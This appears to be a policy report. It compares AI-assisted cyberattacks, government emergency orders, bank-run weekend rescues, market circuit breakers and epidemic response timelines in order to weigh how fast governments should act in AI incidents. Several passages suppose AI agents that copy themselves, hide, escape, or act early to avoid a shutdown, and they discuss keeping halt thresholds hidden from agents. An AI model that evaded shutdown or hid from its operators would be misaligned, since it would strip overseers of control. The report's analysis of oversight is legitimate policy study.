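As far as anyone knows, defenders found the PHP flaws before attackers did, and AI helped them. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) describes two months of preparation by PHP's maintainers, OpenAI, other companies and US agencies before the patches came out. Government help was useful here in the weeks before the emergency. Cloudflare could turn on its protections nine hours early because it took part in the preparation.

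But the same tools had made an old bug dangerous. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but hadn't considered it urgent. A researcher at Wiz, which found the flaws independently, told WIRED that no human attacker could have used the bug.

Hacktron tested how long AI models take to adapt the attack to a new server. The leading models took hours, while the open models it tried failed. If this is right, defenders with access to the best models have an advantage over attackers who rely on open ones, though Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

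AI has done less to speed up patch installation. About 24 million of the services that remained vulnerable ran versions of PHP that its maintainers no longer support, and some owners would have to rewrite their websites to upgrade. AI may eventually help with that work too, but many owners will still have to notice the warning and decide to act. Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

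AI might help defenders most by detecting attacks. Hugging Face used it to connect the warning signs of July's attack. Kutscher found that organisations spotted 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% the year before, but the median time intruders went undetected still rose from 11 days to 14. If AI is speeding up detection, the effect isn't yet visible in that median.

### The first day of four earlier attacks

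The WannaCry worm, which used a hacking tool leaked by the Shadow Brokers, began spreading at about 07:44 UTC on 12 May 2017 and locked files on more than 200,000 computers. At about 15:03 Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the worm's code, which turned out to stop most new infections from doing harm. England's health service declared a major incident at almost the same moment, which helped hospitals cope but did not stop the worm. Earlier government action had more potential to limit the damage, because the health service's digital agency had told hospitals in March and April to install a patch, and those that did were protected.

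NotPetya was faster. Russian military hackers released it on 27 June 2017 through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It resembled ransomware but destroyed data. The journalist Andy Greenberg reports that it brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. Ukraine's cyber police named M.E.Doc as a source the same day. The warning could help companies that hadn't yet installed the update, but it came far too late for the bank. Police seized the software company's servers a week later to prevent another malicious update.

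From March 2020, Russian spies hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' Orion, a program for managing networks. The security company FireEye discovered the code in December and announced it on the 13th. Within hours, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion and confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. The order closed the known way in, but the spies had already had more than eight months to create others. CISA warned that week that they had also broken in by means other than Orion. A day's delay in the order would probably have made little difference to the spies, although nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

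A ransomware gang entered Colonial Pipeline's network on 29 April 2021 through an old remote-access account. An employee found the ransom note shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May, and by 6:10 a.m. the company had shut down its entire pipeline, which carried nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel. The FBI and CISA offered help that day, but the company had already made the most important decision, to shut down. Two days later the Transportation Department relaxed limits on fuel truck drivers' hours, which helped move fuel by road until the pipeline restarted on 12 May. In this case the government did more about the consequences of the shutdown than about the attack.

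### Orders to the government's own agencies

CISA's SolarWinds order shows that the US government can already issue binding cybersecurity orders within hours. Congress created this power in 2015, years before the SolarWinds attack. But the orders bind only federal civilian agencies and exempt national security systems, so the government is in effect acting as the operator of its own systems.

| Issued | Problem | First main deadline |
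|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2020 | Flaw in Windows servers | 1 day |
| 13 December 2020 | Malicious code in SolarWinds Orion | Noon the next day |
| 3 March 2021 | Flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers | Noon on 5 March |
| 31 January 2024 | Flaws in Ivanti remote-access products | 2 days |
| 25 September 2025 | Flaws in Cisco firewalls | End of the next day |

In June 2026 CISA added a standing rule so it doesn't need a new emergency order for every dangerous flaw. Agencies must fix a flaw within three days if attackers are already exploiting it, can automate the attack and can gain total control of a system exposed to the internet. CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason, because it may shorten the time between the release of a patch and attacks on the flaw it fixes. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive,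 bordering on unrealistic".

In June 2024 CISA gave agencies three weeks to fix a PHP flaw, according to a copy of its catalogue in thrunt's *PHP-CGI OS Command Injection Vulnerability*. The US health department (HHS, 2024) warned at the time that attackers had tried to exploit the flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure. The three-week deadline was therefore too slow even before the current generation of AI agents.

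Even a three-day deadline can come late. CISA listed the 2026 PHP flaws as exploited on 26 October and set a deadline of 29 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* (2026). That deadline was eight days after the patch and 12 days after the attempt that Amazon recorded. Three days from the patch would have been 24 October. CISA had urged everyone to patch on the first day, but the catalogue's deadline depended on evidence of exploitation.

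### One victim's clock and everyone else's

Officials and legislatures can't act in the 29 minutes between an attacker's first entry and a breakout, so the argument for fast government action in cyberattacks has to be that it could help organisations the attackers haven't reached yet.

Suppose attackers use AI to attack 200 organisations, ten a day, and take over each one in three hours. The government could not act in time to save the first victim, but a useful warning at the end of the second day would reach 180 organisations before they were attacked, and one at the end of the tenth day would reach 100. Each day of delay leaves ten more organisations unwarned, or fewer than one per hour. If the attackers could hit all 200 in one afternoon, a warning the next morning would be too late for all of them.

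AI could bring attacks closer to that single afternoon, because an AI system can attack many targets at once. NotPetya got close to this in 2017 without AI. The ARTEX attacks have lasted for months, however, and on 13 November the FBI published its alert about attacks that had begun by August. It advised users of ConnectWise's backup service to check their records from at least 1 October, about six weeks before the alert. Security companies may have warned some of these users sooner. For attacks like these, governments could gain weeks by sharing what they know earlier, and they wouldn't need the power to shut down an AI system to do that.

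Companies can send many of these warnings themselves. Amazon, Cloudflare and Microsoft see far more of the internet's traffic than most governments do. Governments are more useful when a warning depends on secret intelligence, when competing companies won't share evidence, or when somebody has to reach organisations that don't pay for security services. They can also help software makers prepare patches in private, as US agencies did before the PHP announcement. All of this works better when officials can act on the day they receive a report, but most of it doesn't need an emergency order.

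Better data could help test these warnings. Insurers and incident-response companies could time each stage of the attacks they handle and record whether an AI system ran the attack. AI companies could do the same for their own incidents. If AI-run attacks were no faster than comparable attacks by skilled people, that would weaken the claim that AI has left defenders with less time.

Governments would also need to know how many organisations were still unharmed when a warning reached them, and how many of those acted on it. CISA can't phone every exposed organisation at once, so it could call the most critical ones first, call the rest in random order, and later compare break-ins between the early and late calls in the random group. If a few hours made a clear difference, governments should pay for staff who can send warnings at night. If most organisations ignored the call, or the attackers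 had already reached them, the money would be better spent on automatic defences and on replacing unmaintained software.

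## What financial crises show about deadlines and automatic halts

Officials rarely know how long they have to respond to a cyberattack, but they usually do with a failing bank, because it has to reopen at a known hour. Several times since 2008, American officials have committed billions of dollars over a weekend to meet such a deadline.

### Why a bank run has a deadline

A bank promises to repay deposits on demand, but it lends most of the money for years. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits and $10 billion in cash. If customers ask for $20 billion in one day, it has to sell loans and bonds quickly, at low prices. The losses give the remaining customers more reason to withdraw. Even a customer who thinks the bank is sound should withdraw her money if she expects others to, because the bank pays whoever comes first.

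A central bank can stop the run by lending to the bank against its assets, so that the bank doesn't have to sell them. Without such a loan, a bank can fail even if its assets are worth more than its debts, Geithner told the Senate in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (2008). He was then president of the New York branch of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. Investment banks can suffer runs too, because they borrow much of their money overnight and their lenders can refuse to renew the loans.

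American stock markets close at 4 p.m. on Friday, and Asian markets open on Sunday evening, New York time. Officials therefore have about 52 hours in which few people can withdraw or sell anything.

### The weekend rescues

| Firm | Main decisions | Existing power | What officials changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Fed loan on Friday 14 March 2008; sale to JPMorgan Chase on Sunday | Fed's emergency lending power, section 13(3) | Terms of the Fed's loan, within eight days |
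| Lehman Brothers | No rescue; bankruptcy at 1:45 a.m. on Monday 15 September 2008 | Fed lending, for one subsidiary only | Nothing, as the bankruptcy was irreversible |
| AIG | Fed loan of up to $85 billion, at 9 p.m. on Tuesday 16 September 2008 | Section 13(3) | Loan terms, in November 2008 and March 2009 |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Closure on Friday 10 March 2023; guarantee of all deposits at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday | State power to close banks; a 1991 exception to the limit on deposit insurance | Friday's refusal to protect large deposits in full, within three days |

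On the evening of Thursday 13 March 2008, officials learned that the investment bank Bear Stearns planned to file for bankruptcy the next morning. Fed examiners studied its books overnight, and after a 5 a.m. conference call the Fed agreed to lend it money through JPMorgan. Geithner says the loan was meant to get Bear to the weekend. It did, but customers left even faster on Friday. JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear just before the Asian markets opened, after the Fed promised to lend $30 billion against Bear's assets.

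The agreement had serious faults. For example, JPMorgan had guaranteed Bear's debts in terms that might have bound it even if Bear's shareholders rejected the sale. The parties spent the next week renegotiating. Bear's shareholders got $10 a share instead of $2, and JPMorgan agreed to absorb the first $1 billion of any loss on the Fed's loan. Investors had needed to hear by Sunday night only that somebody would pay Bear's debts, so the parties could settle the price later.

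Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, ran out of cash six months later. On Friday 12 September, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of the biggest banks that there would be no public money to save it. The British bank Barclays was willing to buy Lehman but could not guarantee its trades without a shareholder vote, and the British authorities would not waive this rule. *Too Big to Fail* (Baxter 2010), written by the New York Fed's chief lawyer, says that the Fed had no legal authority to provide an unlimited guarantee itself, because Lehman lacked the assets to secure one.

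*The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball, 2016) rejects this defence. Ball estimates that a loan of about $88 billion would have kept Lehman open for weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets that an existing Fed programme accepted as security. He found no record that officials checked this before the bankruptcy, and he thinks they underestimated the damage it would do. Officials had only a weekend to study accounts that Ball had years to examine, but they had been worrying about Lehman since March and could have done much of this arithmetic in advance.

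New York Fed officials had avoided some of the preparation for Lehman's failure because they feared it would cause a run. FCIC's *September 2008*, a chapter from the official inquiry into the crisis, describes them as "very reluctant" to ask Lehman for contracts identifying its trading partners, since the request itself might have alarmed the market. Officials were still working on a plan for the failure of an investment bank when Lehman collapsed.

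Lehman's bankruptcy changed Fed officials' view of AIG, a giant insurer. *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found one earlier Fed analysis that had judged that AIG was not a danger to the financial system. In the days before the rescue, estimates of the cash AIG needed rose from $20–40 billion to $124 billion in the worst case. Fed staff never finished a written recommendation on whether to lend. The Fed announced its loan about 43 hours after Lehman filed.

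The Fed deliberately set harsh terms for AIG, and had to ease them twice to keep the company stable. It also demanded 79.9% of AIG's shares, a condition officials set in about a day. In 2015 a federal court held that the Fed had no authority to take the shares, according to a Harvard Law Review comment on *Starr International Co. v. United States*. In 2017, almost nine years after the Fed set the condition, an appeals court ruled that the shareholders had no standing to bring that claim (Justia, *Starr International Co. v. United States, No. 15-5103 (Fed. Cir. 2017)*).

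The run on Silicon Valley Bank was much faster. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise money. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, together about 85% of its deposits. The bank tried to borrow from the Fed but couldn't transfer enough assets in time, and it had not tested its borrowing arrangements in 2022. California's regulator closed it on Friday morning without waiting for the weekend.

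The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits only up to $250,000, and most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was in larger accounts. On Friday the FDIC said that these customers would get part of their money the following week. By Sunday, officials feared that customers would withdraw their money from other banks, and they guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. The guarantee covered even the ten largest accounts, which together held $13.3 billion, and critics said it gave large depositors a reason to ignore risk. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the failure on the bank's managers and on its own supervisors, who had not acted forcefully enough beforehand.

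These weekends are the best evidence in this field for government action within hours. The harm spread quickly, private companies couldn't stop it alone, and officials could act because Congress had given them the powers years earlier. Most of the officials' mistakes came from missing information, which another power would not have given them.

Rescues and AI emergency orders also create very different incentives to report trouble. A failing financial firm wants officials to know it is in trouble because they may lend it money. AIG, for example, asked the Fed for help at least five times in about a week. An AI developer that expects officials to shut down its model has a reason to delay telling them.

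The history of section 13(3), the Fed's emergency lending power, suggests that emergency powers do not always grow. The Minneapolis Fed's *The History of a Powerful Paragraph* reports that some observers wanted the Fed to use it to lend to airlines after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the Fed made no such loans. In 2010 Congress barred the Fed from using the power to rescue a single company and required the Treasury Secretary's approval for each programme.

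### The bailout law that took two weeks

After the AIG rescue, Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets from financial companies. The three-page draft he sent on 20 September 2008 would have barred any court or agency from reviewing his decisions. Officials warned that the financial system might collapse unless Congress acted within days.

The House of Representatives rejected a longer version on 29 September, 228 to 205. The S&P 500, a share index of large American companies, fell nearly 9% that day. The Senate passed a revised bill two days later, and the House approved it on 3 October, 13 days after the first draft.

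The delay improved the law in important ways. Congress released the money in stages, created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and allowed courts to review the Treasury's decisions. It also let the Treasury buy other kinds of financial instrument if officials judged this necessary. Paulson soon decided to buy shares in the banks themselves, which strengthened them more directly than buying their bad assets would have done. His original draft covered only mortgage-related assets, so it might not have allowed this. (Congress also added a good deal that had nothing to do with the crisis, including a tax break for makers of children's wooden arrows.)

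It is harder to say whether the delay did harm. Share prices fell on 29 September, but they also fell about 18% in the week after the law passed, so investors were clearly worried about more than Congress. The Treasury first paid banks on 28 October, 38 days after the draft. Congress took 13 of those days, and officials spent much of the rest changing their plan.

The government also used older powers during the two weeks of debate, which could have been far more expensive without them. When savers began pulling their money out of money market funds, which many people treated as bank accounts, the Treasury guaranteed the funds using a reserve that Congress had created in 1934. The FDIC sold Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, to JPMorgan on 25 September, the day it failed.

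The more harmful delay may have come earlier. Baxter points out that the new law let the Treasury issue guarantees, which the government could not do when Barclays needed one for Lehman. Congress could have passed such a law in the six months after Bear Stearns. Supporters of the bailout can reply that Congress would never have agreed to it before a disaster, and they may be right. That possibility is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to settle AI emergency powers calmly in advance.

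### The bank holiday of 1933

Governments can also close banks on weekdays to gain the time a weekend would give them. In February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks for eight days to stop a run. People who could no longer reach their money in Michigan withdrew money from banks in other states, and depositors there feared that their own banks would close next. By 4 March, when Franklin Roosevelt became president, most states had closed or restricted their banks.

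At 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, Roosevelt ordered every bank in the country to close. He relied on a 1917 law against trading with the enemy, a dubious basis for a peacetime order. On Thursday Congress approved the order retroactively in a law that most members had not read. Officials sorted the banks into those fit to reopen and those that needed help or had to stay shut. The first banks reopened the following Monday, and people brought their money back.

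Officials had too little time to examine thousands of banks properly, so they relied heavily on old inspection reports. The economist William Silber argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009) that the holiday worked because the new law let the Fed supply unlimited cash to the reopened banks, which the public understood as a guarantee. On his account, the pause gave officials time to give depositors a reason to stop withdrawing their money. Michigan's holiday had given depositors no such reason and covered only one state.

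The haste still had a lasting downside. The new law gave presidents emergency powers over money in peacetime, and within a month Roosevelt used them to make people hand in their gold.

### How circuit breakers work

After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges agreed on rules that automatically halt trading when prices fall too far in a day. Under the current rules, before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day.

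The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. On 16 March trading stopped almost as soon as the market opened, and the index ended the day down 12%. It never fell as much as 13% on any of these days, but it kept falling until 23 March, when the Fed announced unlimited purchases of government bonds. The halts gave investors time to think but did not address the cause of their fear.

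A much shorter pause seems to have helped in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A large investor's automated selling program had set off a rapid fall in futures contracts that track the S&P 500. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, while most other buyers withdrew. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover as soon as trading resumed.

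But the pause covered only the futures. Many shares kept falling, and a few traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators responded by extending automatic limits to individual shares.

Knight Capital, a trading company, shows what can happen when an operator has no automatic halt of its own. On 1 August 2012 it began using new trading software, but a technician had failed to install the software on one of eight servers. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., that server began running obsolete code. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders over 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

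Knight owned the faulty server and badly wanted to stop it. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. A simple limit comparing the orders Knight sent with the orders its customers had placed could have stopped the losses within seconds.

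### When a halt speeds up the selling

Circuit breakers can encourage the selling they are supposed to interrupt. Suppose prices have fallen 6% and trading will stop at 7%. An investor who needs cash today may sell immediately, because she might not get another chance. If enough others do the same, their selling can bring the fall to 7% and trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

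In the most famous example, a new Chinese rule halted trading for 15 minutes when a major share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. On 4 January 2016, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. Trading resumed after the pause, and the loss reached 7% within about seven minutes. On 7 January the loss reached 7% within a minute or two after the pause, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

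China's two thresholds for halting trading were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who waited after the first halt risked being unable to sell for the rest of the day. But investors also had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders, so the market might well have fallen sharply without the rule.

Theory supports the magnet effect. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders may sell sooner when a halt looks likely, which makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen and colleagues (2024), reaches a similar conclusion with a different model.

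The evidence from real markets is mixed. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied daily price limits in Taiwan and found a magnet effect near the upper limit, where prices sped up as they approached it, but only weak evidence of one near the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that hits its limit goes into a short auction and then trades again. A working group of American exchanges and other market participants found no significant magnet effect in March 2020, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rules. People seem less likely to rush to trade before a halt when they expect it to be short.

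### An emergency without an opening bell

Bank regulators get a pause when markets close for the weekend, but an AI incident can continue through it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained most of their access over a weekend. In an AI incident, somebody has to create the pause, and nobody can use market hours to determine the deadline.

AI incidents also have no equivalent of a lender of last resort. A central bank can stop a bank run by supplying money, because depositors withdraw largely out of fear and will leave their money in place once they feel safe. Officials can't stop malicious software by reassuring anyone. An early pause helps in both cases, because bank runs and self-copying software both grow faster as they get larger. But after a five-second pause in trading, buyers may return on their own, whereas a paused AI agent may resume where it stopped unless someone has used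 the time to cancel stolen passwords or fix the vulnerability.

The lack of an agreed quantity to measure is a harder problem for governments than for operators. Everyone can see when the S&P 500 has fallen 7%, but no index shows how close a country's AI systems are to causing a disaster. An operator can use a narrower measure, as Knight could have done. If a task should involve sending one megabyte of data to two approved machines, software can shut down an agent that sends a gigabyte or contacts a third machine. It would miss harm done within those limits, such as deleting files the agent had permission to delete.

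A national circuit breaker for AI could also have a magnet effect. If companies expected the government to halt all training once any model passed a certain test score, some might hurry to finish their models before a rival reached that score. An AI agent trying to avoid shutdown might act sooner if it could tell it was near a limit. Exchanges have to publish their thresholds because investors need to know the rules, but an AI operator can hide some of its thresholds from its agents.

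China's mistake is easy to avoid with limits that companies know about. The American thresholds leave six percentage points between the first halt and the second, and seven more before the market closes for the day. A government that began with a brief, limited restriction on an AI system could set a much higher threshold for a full shutdown, so that engineers could use the first pause before anyone expected a shutdown.

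## What disease outbreaks show about days and hours

Officials facing an epidemic have no fixed deadline like the known hour at which a failing bank has to reopen. Each infected person can infect several others, so cases can double repeatedly while officials deliberate. People fear the same kind of growth from an AI agent that copies itself. Still, public-health officials, who have long experience with such growth, mostly set their targets in days.

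### The clocks in the health regulations

The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, set two time limits. According to WHO (2023), the World Health Organization, national officials should assess every report of an urgent event within 48 hours. They then have 24 hours to notify WHO of anything that may be an international emergency. WHO's *Reporting events* lists the four questions they have to answer:

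- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent health event. If the event meets at least two of the regulations' four criteria, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A government can therefore take three days and still comply. Like the reporting deadlines for AI incidents, neither limit restricts how long an outbreak can go unnoticed.

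The 48-hour limit is also in an annex, while the treaty's main article on notification only counts 24 hours from the end of the assessment, so the 24 hours never start if a government doesn't finish assessing. A WHO (2023) compilation of proposed amendments shows that Russia, India, the United States and others wanted to put the 48 hours into the main article.

WHO doesn't have to wait for governments, because the treaty lets it use reports from other sources. In an average month its staff pick out about 1,000 relevant signals, which lead to 35 new events and five rapid risk assessments. An agency that received tens of thousands of AI incident reports would need a similar filter.

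### Seven days, one day, seven days

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and his colleagues proposed a target called 7-1-7. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the responsible authority within one day of detecting it. The authority should complete seven early actions within seven more days, including sending investigators, confirming the disease in a laboratory and informing the public. WHO has since adopted the target, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*.

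*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

| Step | Target | Median | Longest | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 24 days | 71% |
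| All early actions | 7 days | 8 days | 72 days | 49% |

Officials met all three targets in only 27% of the emergencies. They began responding within a day of notification in 80% of the emergencies, but they were usually slow to complete the response.

The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't suspect the disease. Responses stalled mainly because officials lacked money, laboratory results, medicines or protective equipment. None of the 26 categories of obstacles that Bochner and colleagues identified was a lack of legal power. That may be because health ministries already had the powers they needed, which would support granting such powers in advance. But money made a large difference by itself. When Nigeria created a fund that outbreak investigators could draw on quickly, the median time to respond fell from six days to two.

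The countries chose which emergencies to include and graded their own performance, so the true record may be worse. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* covers Liberia's later use of the target on 134 of its 138 public health events from January 2024 to June 2025. The median time to detection was again six days. Most of these events were outbreaks of mpox, which health workers may have learned to recognise.

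### Restricting contact a week earlier

Epidemiologists at Columbia University estimated in 2020 how earlier restrictions would have affected the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States. They modelled the virus spreading within and between 3,142 counties, using data on commuting and other travel, and fitted the model to the cases and deaths reported between 21 February and 3 May. They used it to estimate how fast the virus spread in different places and how much it slowed after 15 March. They then ran the model again with the same slowdown starting a week earlier.

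In the second run, about 35,000 fewer people died by 3 May, a reduction of 54% (95% confidence interval 44% to 64%). In the New York area, the reduction was 86%. Starting two weeks earlier reduced deaths nationwide by 89%. For England, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a separate model and found that confirmed cases would have been 74% lower if measures had come a week sooner.

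Most of this follows from how fast the virus was doubling. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain, explains that if an epidemic starts out growing at a constant rate, delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles the infections, hospital admissions and deaths. A 74% reduction from acting one week earlier is consistent with cases doubling about every 3.6 days.

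The models are strong evidence that acting a week earlier would have saved lives, but weaker evidence of exactly how many. They assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer knew anyone who was ill. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University added in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* that the American model groups all the restrictions together and applies mainly to densely populated areas.

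The count of deaths also stops on 3 May, and some of the people saved by then could have caught the virus later. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* finds that a single temporary restriction, imposed at the first sign of an epidemic, mostly postpones it. The delay still helps if hospitals and vaccine makers use the time. But according to the same paper, an epidemic growing as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to study the disease before deciding.

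*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* looked at real orders and found only a modest relationship between the date of an order and how soon cases and deaths peaked, although regions that acted late took considerably longer to peak. This doesn't refute the models, because the date of the peak is a poor guide to the number of deaths.

### From first report to emergency declaration

WHO's strongest alarm is to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The declaration comes with recommendations, which governments can ignore.

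| | Ebola in West Africa | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First known illness | December 2013 | December 2019 |
| WHO learns of the outbreak | 23 March 2014 | 31 December 2019 |
| Emergency committee first meets | 6 August 2014 | 22 January 2020 |
| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| First report to declaration | 138 days | 30 days |

Doctors in West Africa took about three months to recognise the Ebola outbreak, which eventually killed more than 11,000 people, and WHO took another 138 days to declare an emergency. During those 138 days, reported cases rose from 49 to more than 1,700. Once WHO's emergency committee met, it needed only two days. Internal documents that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in June 2014 but worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies.

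WHO was much faster with COVID-19, but its committee split at its first meeting and the declaration came a week later. In that week confirmed cases rose from under 600 to more than 7,800, partly because laboratories were catching up. Most American restrictions came about six weeks after the declaration. A quicker committee decision would have saved a week at most, and might have made no difference in countries that waited until March to act.

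### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified an unfamiliar influenza virus in soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. The virus resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry commissioned by a later health secretary, reports 13 known illnesses and up to 500 infections, all at Fort Dix. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by an official of the time, puts the number of infections at about 200 and describes the illness as mostly mild.

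CDC's scientific advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures. Over the next five days, nobody found another case outside Fort Dix. On 13 March, CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". On 15 March, the health secretary told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

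Sencer's memo described the situation as "go or no go". Manufacturers grow influenza vaccine in eggs, which they had to order within about two weeks. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but the memo combined production with a plan to inoculate the whole population, so President Ford had to accept or reject both.

One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered him. CDC's staff had a serious argument against storing it. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, while the flu could make people ill within days and travel across the country by air, so officials who waited for an outbreak might be too late.

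Even so, the government didn't have to decide in March whether to vaccinate people. Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and inoculations began on 1 October, 191 days later. Officials could have ordered the vaccine, prepared the clinics and set a date in late summer to decide whether to open them. By then they would have known that the virus hadn't spread during the Southern Hemisphere's winter. Paul O'Neill, a senior budget official, recalled the White House's reasoning as "So why decide twice?" Another participant called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head", fearing that it would leak if Ford rejected it.

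More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme on 16 December to investigate cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Researchers later estimated the added risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases.

Neustadt and Fineberg blamed specialists' overconfidence in theories based on little evidence, and a failure to prepare to reconsider the decision. They also criticised a "premature commitment to deciding more than had to be decided". They didn't think Ford was playing party politics, and they credited the programme with the monitoring that revealed the side effect. Their closing chapter, *Reflections*, discusses a recommendation by Congress's audit office that officials who decide on very limited data should set dates for reviewing the decision.

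Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defended the choice by arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. That is a good reason for making the vaccine, since unused doses would have cost only money, but a much weaker one for injecting millions of healthy people eight months after the outbreak, when the virus had still not reappeared.

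### Delay and doubling time

The harm from waiting depends on how long the delay is relative to the doubling time, as it does with copies of an AI agent. *Social distancing to slow the US COVID-19 epidemic* estimates that American cases doubled every 3.8 days before social distancing began and every 8 days three weeks afterwards. The rise in Ebola cases between WHO's first report and its emergency declaration implies a doubling time of about 27 days.

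| Outbreak | Doubling time | One hour's delay | One day's delay | One week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, before distancing | 3.8 days | 0.8% more cases | 20% more | 3.6 times as many |
| COVID-19, after three weeks of distancing | 8 days | 0.4% more | 9% more | 1.8 times as many |
| Ebola, March to August 2014 | 27 days | 0.1% more | 3% more | 1.2 times as many |

If officials facing early COVID-19 had decided in one hour instead of one day, and the rest of the response had also come 23 hours sooner, there would have been about 16% fewer cases. Detecting the outbreak a week earlier and acting on it just as promptly would have meant 72% fewer. Health agencies can often gain days by improving detection because some outbreaks go unnoticed for weeks, but officials who already decide within a day can save only hours by deciding faster.

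Ebola and COVID-19 are exceptions, since governments knew about both for weeks before taking their strongest measures. But poor detection also contributed to the American delay on COVID-19. The Columbia team estimated that official counts in mid-March included only about 18% of infections, so officials were making decisions about an epidemic several times larger than the reported one.

An AI agent could spread faster than any of these diseases. In the Columbia model, a newly infected person took about three and a half days to become contagious, but a copied program could start copying itself as soon as it was running. If the number of copies doubled every hour, a one-hour delay would matter as much as a delay of nearly four days did in March 2020. Epidemics therefore don't rule out an AI emergency in which hours matter.

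Officials could also learn sooner whether an AI measure had worked. *Social distancing to slow the US COVID-19 epidemic* reports that distancing had reduced total reported cases by about 6% after one week and 69% after three. An operator that halts an agent on its own machines can often confirm within minutes that the agent has stopped. The operator can also restart the agent if the alarm was false, whereas officials in 1976 could not undo a vaccination. Both differences make a brief precautionary halt easier to justify than a mass vaccination.

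Officials could still repeat the mistake of deciding too much at once, for example by issuing one order that covers both an urgent halt and retraining requirements that could wait a week.

Detection may be harder with AI, partly because an agent might hide. Investigators also have no test to determine whether an agent's odd behaviour is a harmless fault or the start of an escape, whereas laboratories could identify the Fort Dix virus from a few samples.

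## How well leaders decide when they have minutes or hours

An official may have to choose a response within the hour without being able to tell whether the incident is a harmless fault or an escaping AI agent. With so little time, the official may choose the wrong action, or the right action may take effect too late.

### Deciding in seconds

Insects, rodents and primates all tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster (Heitz 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*). The usual explanation is that a decision-maker collects evidence until it reaches a threshold, and hurrying lowers the threshold.

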